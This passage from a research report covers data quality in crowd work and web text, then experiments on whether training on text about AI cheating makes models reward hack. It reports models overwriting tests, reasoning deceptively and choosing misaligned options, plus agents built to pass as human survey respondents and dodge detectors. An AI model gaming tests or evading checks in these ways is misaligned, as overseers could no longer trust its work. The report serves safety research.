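| Prolific, July 2023 | Summary, AI not mentioned | 168 | 33–35% |
| Prolific, July 2023 | Summary, direct request not to use AI | About 80 | 24% |
| Prolific, summer 2025 | Survey, no request | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, summer 2025 | Survey, request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
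| MTurk, summer 2025 | Survey, no request | 49 | 83.7% |

The lower rates on Prolific in 2025 do not show that AI use fell, because the tasks differed. A chatbot is more obviously useful for summarising a medical abstract than for giving one's opinion of drones. The request not to use AI may have worked, but the difference between four suspected users in one group of 50 and none in another could also be chance.

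Suspected AI users did not seem to save time. They took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant. They also did worse on a comprehension question (67% correct, compared with 91%). But 41 of the 46 suspected users were on MTurk and nearly all the others were on Prolific, so these results may reflect differences between the platforms more than the effects of AI use.

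Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another 51 people on MTurk. At least 27.5% may still have used a model, and some seem to have switched off the code that blocked pasting. In addition, 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

### Automated respondents

AI agents can also complete entire surveys on their own. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) warns that such agents could ruin this kind of research. He built one that imitates mouse movements, hesitations and typing errors. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that tracks its members over time. Two of these critics have worked for or advised Prolific, which runs such a platform.

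The newest estimates of how often agents answer surveys disagree. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. The detected responses looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Prolific funded the study and built its main detection tool. The tool correctly classified all 125 agent runs and all 124 human ones, but Westwood told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that outsiders could not verify the claims because Prolific had not released the tool.

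Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed their AI tests, depending on the platform. People tested in person failed 2.4% of the time. If the tests catch every agent and online participants make the same mistakes as people tested in person, the share of agents is

(*f* − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024)

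where *f* is the share who failed. This gives about 4% for the best platform and 40% for the worst. If people at home pay less attention than people in a laboratory, the true shares are lower, which might explain some of the disagreement.

A video test suggests that AI agents are rare on Prolific. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) compared online participants with AI agents and people in a laboratory. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check that only 17% of agents passed. Since 83% of agents failed the check, agents would make up only about 2.4% of Prolific respondents even if they accounted for all of the 2% who failed. This assumes that the agents on Prolific are no better at the test than the ones the researchers tried.

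Such tests may not work for long. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing text detectors easily caught simple AI use but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent. Combining several behavioural clues improved detection.

### Random answers and rented accounts

People can also produce bad data without AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* cites an estimate by Justin Sulik, a psychologist who studies online research, that 5% to 10% of responses are junk, depending on the platform. The article also describes work by Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, on MTurk accounts with a history of bad data. His team showed the account users pictures of objects that have different names in American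 and Indian English, such as an eggplant, or "brinjal" in India, and 96% gave the Indian names. Video interviews confirmed that suspected bots were people, many with poor English. They tended to answer "yes", which can help someone qualify for more paid surveys.

Litman also found people trading MTurk accounts on Facebook. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a similar trade in AI training. People in low-wage countries rent accounts registered in Europe or North America and share the pay with the owners. One man in Kenya said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Outlier says it verifies identities and deactivates suspicious accounts, but has not said how many it closes. In Xu and Malkin's basic survey, 40.8% of MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. This may indicate coordinated accounts, although unrelated people can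 share part of an address.

No one seems to have published a cheating rate for the people who train commercial models. One contractor told Cox that "tons" of workers in a group of thousands had been caught using AI. Another, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises leaked documents about Scale AI's work for Google in 2023 and 2024. The documents describe contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said that many of these contributors still got paid. Scale AI disputed the story and said it removed spam before sending data to customers.

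### Poor pay, unclear rules and real cheating

Some of this conduct is clearly cheating. Mercor, which hires contractors for OpenAI projects, says its contracts ban language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one, so a contractor who pastes in a chatbot's answer is breaking a known rule. But Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all AI use as cheating, and ask whether text written with a spellchecker should count as synthetic. A worker who drafts an answer and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar may see no difference between that and using a spellchecker.

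Researchers can also mistake the effects of a bad task for fraud. A 2022 study of MTurk concluded that fewer than 3% of its responses came from real people. In *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) put much of the responsibility for such results on researchers. Sulik objects that the 2022 study counted unfinished questionnaires, treated failed attention checks as evidence of bots, and paid too little for a long and boring task.

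Workers describe conditions that make careful work difficult. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 American data workers, reports median pay of $15 an hour. It found that 87% regularly received tasks without adequate training, and that more than half of those with an estimated time per task thought it was often too short for accurate work. The union campaigns for these workers, so it has an interest in the result, but AlgorithmWatch's interviews describe similar problems. SOMO, a Dutch research group, cites reports of very low wages in Kenya and pay below the legal minimum in the Philippines.

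Companies can also punish workers unfairly. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that the company suspended him for an unspecified breach of policy, never paid the $20 to $30 he had earned, and did not properly answer his questions. A contractor who admitted using AI on an OpenAI project told Cox, "I just needed a little boost".

Low pay cannot fully explain why workers cut corners, because Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour on both Prolific and MTurk and found very different rates of corner-cutting. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered experiment with about 4,000 planned participants, varies base pay to measure its effect more directly.

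### What reaches the model

A chatbot's answer can be good even if the worker falsely presents it as their own. In the 2023 follow-up, summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept 40.1% of the abstract's important keywords, compared with 31.2% for human ones, but they were also more similar to one another. A model trained on them would learn to summarise in a chatbot's style, but not to hand its work to a chatbot, because the text doesn't show the worker doing that.

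Passing off AI-written answers as human matters more when the data are supposed to record what people think. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Most of the suspected users were on MTurk, so AI may not explain the whole gap. But a model trained on AI-written answers as if they were human would learn a distorted picture of what people want.

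A model trained to imitate examples can copy a shortcut that is visible in them. If a dataset pairs open-ended questions with the answer "yes", the model learns to answer that way. It could also learn to write gibberish or include a chatbot's menu text in its answers. One participant in Xu and Malkin's study pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT" along with an answer, but deleted them before submitting it. Developers can remove obvious junk or give it less weight, as they can with rolling stops, so the shortcuts that remain are likely to be those that can't be detected from the text.

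Ratings are different because the dataset holds only the worker's choice. Suppose a share *p* of careful raters prefer the better of two answers, and a share *e* of all raters click at random. The better answer then wins in

(1 − *e*)*p* + *e*/2

of the comparisons. With *p* at 90% and *e* at 10%, its share falls from 90% to 86%. If the careless 10% instead reversed the choices that careful raters would make, it would fall to 82%. The better answer still wins easily in both cases, so a few careless or hostile raters do limited damage when many people rate the same answers. A shortcut that most raters share is more harmful. If hurried workers picked the longer answer without reading either, the model would learn to write long answers, and hiring more such workers would not help.

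Training data for agents that operate computers could include the shortcut itself. A screen recording would show a worker pasting in a chatbot's reply, just as a keystroke log would show what the Phoenix schedulers did. An agent trained on the recording could learn to paste in chatbot replies too.

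## What share of crawled web pages concerns rule-breaking

Most pretraining text comes from web pages, which programs called crawlers download in bulk. Developers usually get the pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives away its archive, and filter them before training. No published study appears to have counted the pages that contain metric gaming, so their share can only be inferred from studies of related things. Even a perfect count would not give the share for the whole web, because Common Crawl covers only a part of it, which its main engineer called "very, very small" in a quote from *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024).

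### Why plane crashes get more text than car crashes

Reporting bias, the gap between what happens and what people write about, can be very large. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compares crash figures for the United States in 2006 with the number of times phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" appeared in about a trillion words of web text from around the same year. The last column shows the ratio of the two.

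| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The text also covers crashes from other years and countries, so people did not write 7,300 times about each of those 83 accidents. But this affects all three rows and can hardly explain an 18,000-fold difference between cars and aeroplanes. Aeroplanes had 0.002% of the crashes in the table and 23% of the mentions.

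In the same text, "murdered" appears almost five times as often as "hugged", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". Gordon and Van Durme attribute this to writers leaving out what readers can assume and including what readers will find interesting. People mention that a pencil is blue, but rarely that it is yellow. They also mention unsurprising things they care about, such as the homes lost in a forest fire, and leave out unusual but trivial facts, such as a scratch on someone's arm. The bias also depends on genre, since a sports page and a business newspaper over-report different events.

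People write a lot about a scandal like Atlanta's, as they do about a plane crash, because it is surprising and important to readers. They rarely write about a driver who rolls through an empty junction, just as they rarely mention a scratch on the arm. They write even less about honest conduct, such as a teacher leaving the answer sheets alone. Text can therefore leave out nearly all routine gaming and still mention gaming more often than honesty.

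The data-share formula gives an idea of how strong this effect can be. In the web text, mentions of lateness outnumber mentions of punctuality by 15 to 1. If people were on time nine times out of ten, a late arrival would be about 140 times as likely to be mentioned as a punctual one. The nine-in-ten figure is only an illustration, and the 15-to-1 ratio is based on two short phrases, which catch a small part of what people write about punctuality.

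A model's answers need not match these frequencies. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana", and a small language model called RoBERTa gave green as the usual colour of bananas. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested larger models on 198 objects that have one typical colour. The colour that appears most often beside the object's name in books was correct for 43.9% of the objects. The largest version of GPT-3, given five examples, was correct for 82.3%.

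Text also contains indirect evidence of what is normal, which may be how larger models manage this. Gordon and Van Durme point out that someone who writes "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" reveals that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, a remark about the only driver who ever stops at a certain sign reveals that most drivers don't.

It is less clear that models can learn how often people game a metric. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five models that are now old. The models nearly always gave a possible event a higher probability than an impossible one, such as a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent in favouring a likely event over one that was possible but unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. Estimating how often people cheat means judging how likely cheating is, so text may be a poorer guide to it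 than to the colour of bananas.

### Pages that discuss illegal activity and pages that promote it

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Omni, a language model, to classify 3 million web pages, one million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. C4 and FineWeb are filtered datasets built from Common Crawl. The model labelled each page as unrelated to, discussing or promoting each of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activity, and self-harm. For example, an article about ethical hacking discusses illegal activity, while a guide to buying drugs on hidden websites promotes it.

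| Dataset | Discuss illegal activity | Promote illegal activity | Discuss any of the five harms | Promote any of the five harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.6% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| C4 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | 2.4% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 3.9% |

The distinction between discussing and promoting rule-breaking does not exactly match the distinction between describing and demonstrating it. The guide to buying drugs promotes the act, but it still describes the act by giving instructions. A leaked conversation in which two people arranged a drug sale would demonstrate the act.

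The share of pages that discuss illegal activity is four times as high in FineWeb as in Common Crawl. Mendu and colleagues found that Common Crawl has more shopping sites, which quality filters remove, and that the filtered datasets have more news, health and law. Removing pages unrelated to crime raises the share that discuss it. If 6 pages in 1,000 discuss illegal activity and a filter removes 750 of the others, the share rises from 0.6% to 2.4% (6 in 250). The datasets also draw on different crawls, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

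According to Mendu and colleagues, C4 and FineWeb drop pages that contain certain sexual and hateful words. This lowers the share of sexual content but hardly changes the share that promotes illegal activity, because a guide to smuggling that contains none of those words passes the filter.

Other quality filters have different effects. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of crawled text by topic and found that 3.1% concerned crime and law. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that selects for educational value, lowered this share to 2.2%, while DCLM-fasttext, which selects text similar to a reference set made up mostly of chatbot conversations, raised it to 3.3%. FineWeb-Edu also raised the share of academic writing from 2.7% to 9.7%. A developer who used it would train a model on less crime reporting and more research papers, some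 with fabricated or selectively reported results.

### Why illegal activity is a poor proxy for metric gaming

Smuggling accounted for 47% of the pages that promoted illegal activity, and hacking for 33%. If no page belongs to both groups and the proportions are the same in each dataset, pages promoting all other crimes, including guides to financial fraud, make up between 0.14% and 0.18% of all pages.

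Pages that discuss illegal activity would not include much of the metric gaming in schools, hospitals and laboratories. A hospital that cancels follow-up appointments to meet a target for new patients breaks no law, and neither does a scientist who runs 20 tests and reports one. A news story about Wells Fargo might count as discussing illegal activity, but a blog post about Hacktoberfest would not. The category also includes pages about crimes such as smuggling, and most smugglers are not trying to raise a score. The 0.7–0.9% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of pages that promote metric gaming.

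The figure is also uncertain as a measure of illegal activity. Two experts labelled 491 test pages, which the researchers had selected to include many harmful ones. For pages that promote illegal activity, the model's precision (the share of flagged pages that were flagged correctly) and its recall (the share of such pages that it flagged) were both 77%. Only 21 of the 491 pages promoted illegal activity, so this works out to the model wrongly flagging about 1% of the rest. If it wrongly flagged ordinary pages at the same rate, mistakes alone could account for the whole 0.7–0.9%. Ordinary pages are probably easier to classify than the test pages, but the published figures do not show how much easier.

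Mendu and colleagues trace many of the errors to pages that only report an incident. A count of pages about metric gaming would have the same problem, because much of the text about it is news.

### Keyword stuffing

One kind of metric gaming is common enough on the web that a published classification includes it. Search engines rank pages partly by the words on them, so some publishers fill their pages with popular search terms that are useless to readers. Such a page counts as demonstrated conduct because publishing the text is itself the gaming.

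Wettig and colleagues sorted their text by format as well as by topic. The spam and adverts category, which includes keyword stuffing, made up 2.2% of the tokens. The educational filter cut that share to 0.5%, and DCLM-fasttext to 1.4%.

The 2.2% includes ordinary short adverts and pages with no apparent purpose as well as keyword stuffing, but it excludes stuffed pages that the classifier labelled as product pages or blogs. The researchers had also removed a lot of junk and duplicate text before classifying the pages, so the raw crawl probably contains more keyword stuffing. The figure is still the closest thing to a measurement of how much crawled text demonstrates gaming. A model that imitated these pages would learn to write similar ones, but that is only weak evidence that it would cheat at anything else.

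### Audits of fraud and deception

The closest thing to a count of concealed conduct comes from searching for known cases. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched for retracted papers in peS2o, a public training dataset of scientific papers. Gracia matched the titles and years of 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and estimated that about 12,229 of them were in the dataset. For 79% of a sample, nothing in the dataset mentioned the retraction, so a model would be trained on them as ordinary science.

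The first check of the matching failed, with 25 of 30 matches correct. Gracia then checked another 150, found 145 correct, and lowered the estimate to allow for the errors. An AI model did nearly all the reading, which Gracia calls the main limitation of the study.

Most retracted papers are not known to be fabricated. The notices cite falsification or fabrication for 7% of the matched papers (about 860), paper mills or manipulated peer review for 22%, and duplicated or manipulated images for 17%. A notice can give several reasons, so between 22% and 46% of the papers, or roughly 2,700 to 5,600, fall into at least one of these groups. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) had similar results. Language models sorted 16,663 retraction notices and classed 1,540 (9%) as fraud, a category that included image manipulation and findings of misconduct. The other notices were for reasons including honest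 errors, plagiarism and publishers' mistakes.

Like tallies of known corporate fraud, these counts include only papers that somebody caught. For those papers, Gracia suggests attaching the retraction notice to the document in the training data, so that the text describes conduct it would otherwise conceal. An experiment with corrected passages of European Union law suggests that models can use such labels. When asked which of two versions applied, models chose the corrected one about half the time without labels. With labels, the four larger models chose it 99–100% of the time. But the labels were in the question, so the experiment did not test their effect in training data.

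*The Secret Agenda* (2025) discusses documents from a famous corporate fraud case, evidently the Enron e-mails, as a possible way for models to learn deception. These e-mails make up about 0.16% of the Pile, an early public training dataset. Many are presumably about meetings and other routine business, so any that demonstrate fraud must make up a smaller share.

Companies' published reports are rare in crawled text. Wang and Levy collected more than 159 billion tokens of business disclosures for *BeanCounter* and found less than 0.1% of this text in datasets based on Common Crawl. Unless developers add such filings separately, a model will be trained on few statements like those in Wells Fargo's annual reports and will learn about the company mainly from what other people wrote.

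Some audits search for particular websites or phrases. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 web domains linked to a Russian propaganda network. Searching by domain suits propaganda, which can fill whole sites, but it suits metric gaming less well because metric gaming is scattered across sites that mostly contain other things.

Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built search indexes for several large training datasets. A search for "vaccines cause autism" returned pages that made the claim and pages that refuted it. A search for "p-hacking" would likewise find textbooks that condemn the practice but miss most p-hacked papers, whose authors had no reason to use the word.

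### Choosing what to count

A direct count of metric gaming would need a specific dataset, after the developer had filtered it and removed duplicates. It should include tokens as well as pages, because a long page influences training more than a short one. A person or a model could then answer four questions about each page.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| What kind of conduct does the page contain? | Lawful gaming, rule circumvention, cheating, falsification, none |
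| How does the conduct appear? | Described, described with usable instructions, demonstrated |
| How does the writer treat it? | With approval, neutrally, with disapproval |
| Does the page show honest conduct where gaming was possible? | Yes, no |

The last question is included because a model learns how often gaming follows a particular kind of beginning. The number of stories about altered exams means little without the number of texts in which somebody could have altered an exam but did not. The answers leave out concealed rule-breaking because pages that conceal it look honest. Researchers would have to estimate it from outside evidence, such as lists of retractions.

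Wettig and colleagues provide an example of how to write the definitions. They drafted categories, had a language model sort sample pages, read the results, and merged categories the model could not distinguish. They also wrote rules for borderline cases and shuffled the order of the categories for every page because the order affected some answers.

### How many pages to read

If *p* is the true share of pages with gaming and *n* is the number of pages in a random sample, the standard error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is small, dividing this by *p* gives approximately

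relative error = 1/√(*np*)

The accuracy therefore depends on *np*, the expected number of gamed pages in the sample. An error of 20% requires 25 such pages, because 1/√25 is 0.2. If the true share is 0.01%, the sample must contain 25/0.0001 = 250,000 pages.

About a third of samples would miss the truth by more than one standard error. For 95% of samples to come within 20% of the truth, the sample would need about 96 gamed pages, and so 960,000 pages in all. It would need to be larger still if many pages came from the same website, because such pages resemble each other. A person who read one page a minute would need almost 4,200 hours for 250,000 pages, or about two years of full-time work.

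### Why most flagged pages would be false alarms

A classifier could read the pages much faster, but when the conduct is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. Suppose 0.05% of pages contain gaming, and the classifier catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. In a million pages, it would correctly flag 400 and wrongly flag about 5,000.

| Pages | Number | Flagged |
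|---|---|---|
| With gaming | 500 | 400 |
| Without gaming | 999,500 | About 5,000 |

Only 400 of the 5,400 flagged pages, about 7%, are correctly flagged. A researcher who reported the flagged share, 0.54%, would overstate the amount of gaming 11-fold. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.04%.

In principle, arithmetic can correct for the errors. If *f* is the flagged share, *u* the false-positive rate and *v* the recall, the true share is

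*p* = (*f* − *u*)/(*v* − *u*)

With the numbers above, this is (0.54% − 0.5%)/(80% − 0.5%), which gives the correct 0.05%. But the answer depends on the small difference between 0.54% and 0.5%. If the researcher believed the false-positive rate was 0.5% but it was really 0.45%, the flagged share would be 0.49%, and the formula would give a negative share of gaming.

The same caution applies to any share that comes straight from a classifier, because the classifier's errors can make it too high or too low. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a safety classifier over a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3, a pretraining dataset. Documents that scored 3 or more on its 0-to-5 scale, which they treated as harmful, made up 5.5% of the tokens.

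### Human checks

People would therefore have to read some of the flagged pages. A random sample of 1,000 of the 5,400 would include about 74 correctly flagged pages, enough to estimate their total number to within about 11% (one standard error).

Missed cases are harder to measure. The classifier in the example misses 100 gamed pages among about 995,000 unflagged ones, or roughly one in 10,000, so estimating their number from a random sample would again take hundreds of thousands of pages. Researchers could instead sample more heavily from unflagged pages that the classifier nearly flagged or that contain words such as "loophole" and "falsified", then correct for the oversampling. They could also test the classifier on known examples, but news stories about famous scandals would be a poor choice because they are easier to recognise than a passing remark about a colleague who falsifies figures.

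Rarity also makes the classifier harder to train. Wettig and colleagues had a large model label 80,000 pages for the main stage of training, then trained a much smaller model to copy its decisions. That worked for categories that each make up a fair share of the web. If 0.05% of pages contain gaming, 80,000 random pages would include only about 40 examples. A search index like the one Altemir Marinas and colleagues built could supply more, though it would favour pages that name the conduct openly.

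The human readers also need to agree with each other. Mendu and colleagues' two experts, each with more than five years of experience, had an agreement score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They discussed the pages they disagreed about and refined their guidelines. Readers would probably disagree more about lawful gaming than about drug dealing, because they would have to judge what a measure was for and whether the conduct served that purpose.

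The two AI models that first sorted the 16,663 notices for *Retractions Revisited* disagreed on only 297. Such agreement can't replace human checks, because models that learned from similar text could make the same mistake about what counts as fraud.

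## Experiments that change how much cheating a model reads about

To test whether training on pages about gaming changes what a model does, researchers train copies of the model on different text and give the copies the same tasks. Even an exact count of such pages could not answer that question. Most of these experiments use synthetic document training, in which an AI system writes thousands of articles, papers and stories that state chosen facts, and the model trains on them as if they were ordinary web pages.

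### Documents about a Claude that cheats

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) tests whether training a model on descriptions of cheating is enough to make it cheat. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and presented their results as preliminary. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents about a fictional Claude, one in which it reward hacks whenever it gets the chance and one in which it never does. The documents describe reward hacking in general terms and contain no examples of it.

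The researchers trained several pretrained models on each set, then gave them tasks with a temptation to cheat. One task asked for a persuasive review of a phone that emphasised its strengths. A response counted as reward hacking if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported faults. The table gives the share of responses that counted as reward hacking for XL, the largest model in the series, and for Haiku, a separate model.

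| Model | Before the documents | After documents in which Claude cheats | After documents in which it never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

Both sets used terms related to reward hacking about equally often, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the gap between the last two columns. Two smaller models did not fit this pattern. In one, the documents about cheating did not raise the rate, and the researchers don't know why. In the other, the documents against cheating did not lower it, but that model often gave irrelevant answers anyway.

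The differences between the columns are more informative than the percentages, because some of the criteria were vague. One criterion was whether the model had used pretentious language, which an honest model might do.

It is also unclear what the models learned. The documents about cheating described Claude's character, but they also included the claim that reward hacking is always the most efficient way to get a high reward. A model could have cheated more because it took the documents as a description of itself, or because it learned that cheating works. News stories about Wells Fargo could teach a model something about whether gaming a metric works, but they do not describe the model.

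Documents against cheating can also draw a model's attention to the reward. XL's written reasoning mentioned maximising reward in 0.5% of responses at first and in 7.3% after the documents about cheating. After the documents against cheating, the figure was 2.2%, probably because some of them argued that doing what the user wants is the best way to maximise reward.

### Overwritten tests and later training

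The researchers also looked for a rarer and more blatant kind of cheating. They gave Haiku simple programming problems along with the code that would mark its answers. Comments in that code pointed out a flaw that let a submission replace the test with one that always passed. Beforehand, the models had a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctly formatted answers.

Haiku tried to overwrite the test on 0.02% of problems without training on the documents, 0.09% after training on those about cheating and 0.01% after those against it. Only the model trained on documents about cheating succeeded, on 0.03% of problems. It made more than four times as many attempts as Haiku did without the documents, but the difference was only seven attempts per 10,000 problems.

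More realistic post-training removed the worst effects. Hu and colleagues tried training on example answers and, separately, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Both reduced test overwriting to zero or nearly zero. Deception also returned to normal, except that one version of the reinforcement learning left deceptive reasoning at 1.5% rather than the normal 0.1%. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained after every method, though some may be due to chance. Commercial developers normally use both kinds of training in turn, which would probably remove more of these effects.

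An effect that post-training hides may still influence what a model learns next. In a further experiment, models trained on helpful example answers rarely reasoned about reward. The researchers then used reinforcement learning that rewarded reward hacks as well as honest solutions. All the models cheated more, but those that had earlier been trained on text about Claude cheating reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

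These experiments used a large amount of text about cheating, about 150 million tokens, and trained the models on it three times at the very end of pretraining. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. Similar text on the web is scattered among other material, and Hu and colleagues did not think their results pointed to an immediate danger in the models of the time.

### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

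Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the text from the start of pretraining. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model read ordinary web text, and another read the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two read the ordinary text with about 1% machine-written documents added. AI systems behaved badly in one model's added documents and well in the other's.

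The filter was a blocklist meant to catch any discussion of AI, as well as negative mentions of other intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, but because its scope was so broad, this figure is not the share of web text about AI misconduct.

The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of short scenarios. Each scenario had two options, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers intend. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The machine-written documents covered the scenarios based on articles. They didn't cover a second group, based on a textbook, which the researchers held back to see whether any effect would carry over.

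| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples raised the rate by only six points on the scenarios they covered and not at all on the others. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned option 50% of the time, so the 51% does not show a preference for misconduct. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook scenarios. But they often described an AI that considered a bad option and rejected it, so the model may mainly have learned how stories of this kind end.

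Filtering is the only one of these changes that involved text already on the web. It lowered misaligned choices by 14 points on the article scenarios and 18 on the textbook ones, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI affects how a model predicts an AI will act. Because the filter removed many kinds of text at once, the result does not show which kinds contributed to the drop.

All four models then had the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option in 34% of the article scenarios, and the model with good examples in 9%. The model with bad examples, which had done worse than the unfiltered one before post-training, now did better. Tice and colleagues suggest that reading about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, and they cite research in which toxic text in pretraining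 led to safer models. The reversal depended on timing, since some models that read the bad examples only late in training still did worse after post-training.

The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to random variation between training runs. The scenarios also measure choices rather than actions, and Ozer and Nti found that models' choices in dilemmas poorly predicted whether they cheated on code.

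### The same documents in a larger model

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers used these documents on a more capable model and tested its actions. They took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and made three versions. They trained one on 340 million tokens of the good examples, one on the same amount of the bad examples, and one on neither. They then trained all three to reason, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems, without any safety training.

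On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. That order did not hold in more realistic conversations, where both versions that had read documents behaved at least as well as the one that had read neither. On one test, the version that had read bad examples behaved better than the one that had read good examples. In tests of the models as agents, which included coding problems that no one could pass honestly, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

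These results seem to conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, who used different documents. Hu's documents named the model and were about reward hacking, which was also what the tests measured. OpenAI used documents that covered a wider range of AI misconduct, of which cheating on code was at most a small part. Reading about misconduct may therefore change a model's behaviour mainly when the description closely matches the model's situation. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

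### A model that approved of reward hacking

A model that learns to reward hack during reinforcement learning can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, for example by helping people with harmful plans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but it misbehaves less in other ways.

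In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether documents could have the same effect in advance. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights, on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model began describing reward hacking favourably, even when someone argued against it. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and it learned to hack nearly all of them.

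The documents did not prevent the wider misconduct, and seem to have made it worse. On a combined measure where higher is worse, the four training runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to split nine runs into groups of four and five, this one gives the largest difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.008). Inoculation prompting during the reinforcement learning did keep misconduct close to the level of models that never learned to hack.

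Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association more easily than undo an old one. To test this, they trained the model on about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to a preference for consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. The original model did not associate the two. After reinforcement learning, the new model gave consequentialist reasons significantly more often than models trained with only the documents or only reinforcement learning.

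If that is right, a modest number of documents that praise or excuse gaming might change how a model describes gaming without undoing what it learned from pretraining. The experiment used one model, one set of coding problems and a light form of training that adjusts only a small number of added parameters, so more training on such documents might have a larger effect. Documents may also work better when combined with examples. Anthropic found that a model behaved better as an agent if it was trained on documents about its intended values before it was fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller dataset of example answers. The documents helped at every amount of fine-tuning tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

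### Training on the cheating itself

The documents in these experiments describe misconduct, but fine-tuning can use examples of the misconduct itself. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues fine-tuned small models on answers to programming problems in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). Each problem came with one test, and a cheating answer returned the value that the test expected. Cheating answers made up none, half or all of each dataset. Models trained only on cheating answers learned to cheat on new problems.

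The researchers added a sentence to each training problem asking for code that would pass the given test and fail on other inputs, but left the answers unchanged. Models trained this way cheated less on new problems that did not include the sentence. With two of the four wordings tried, a model trained only on cheating answers wrote more correct solutions than it had before fine-tuning. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the meaning of the added sentence mattered.

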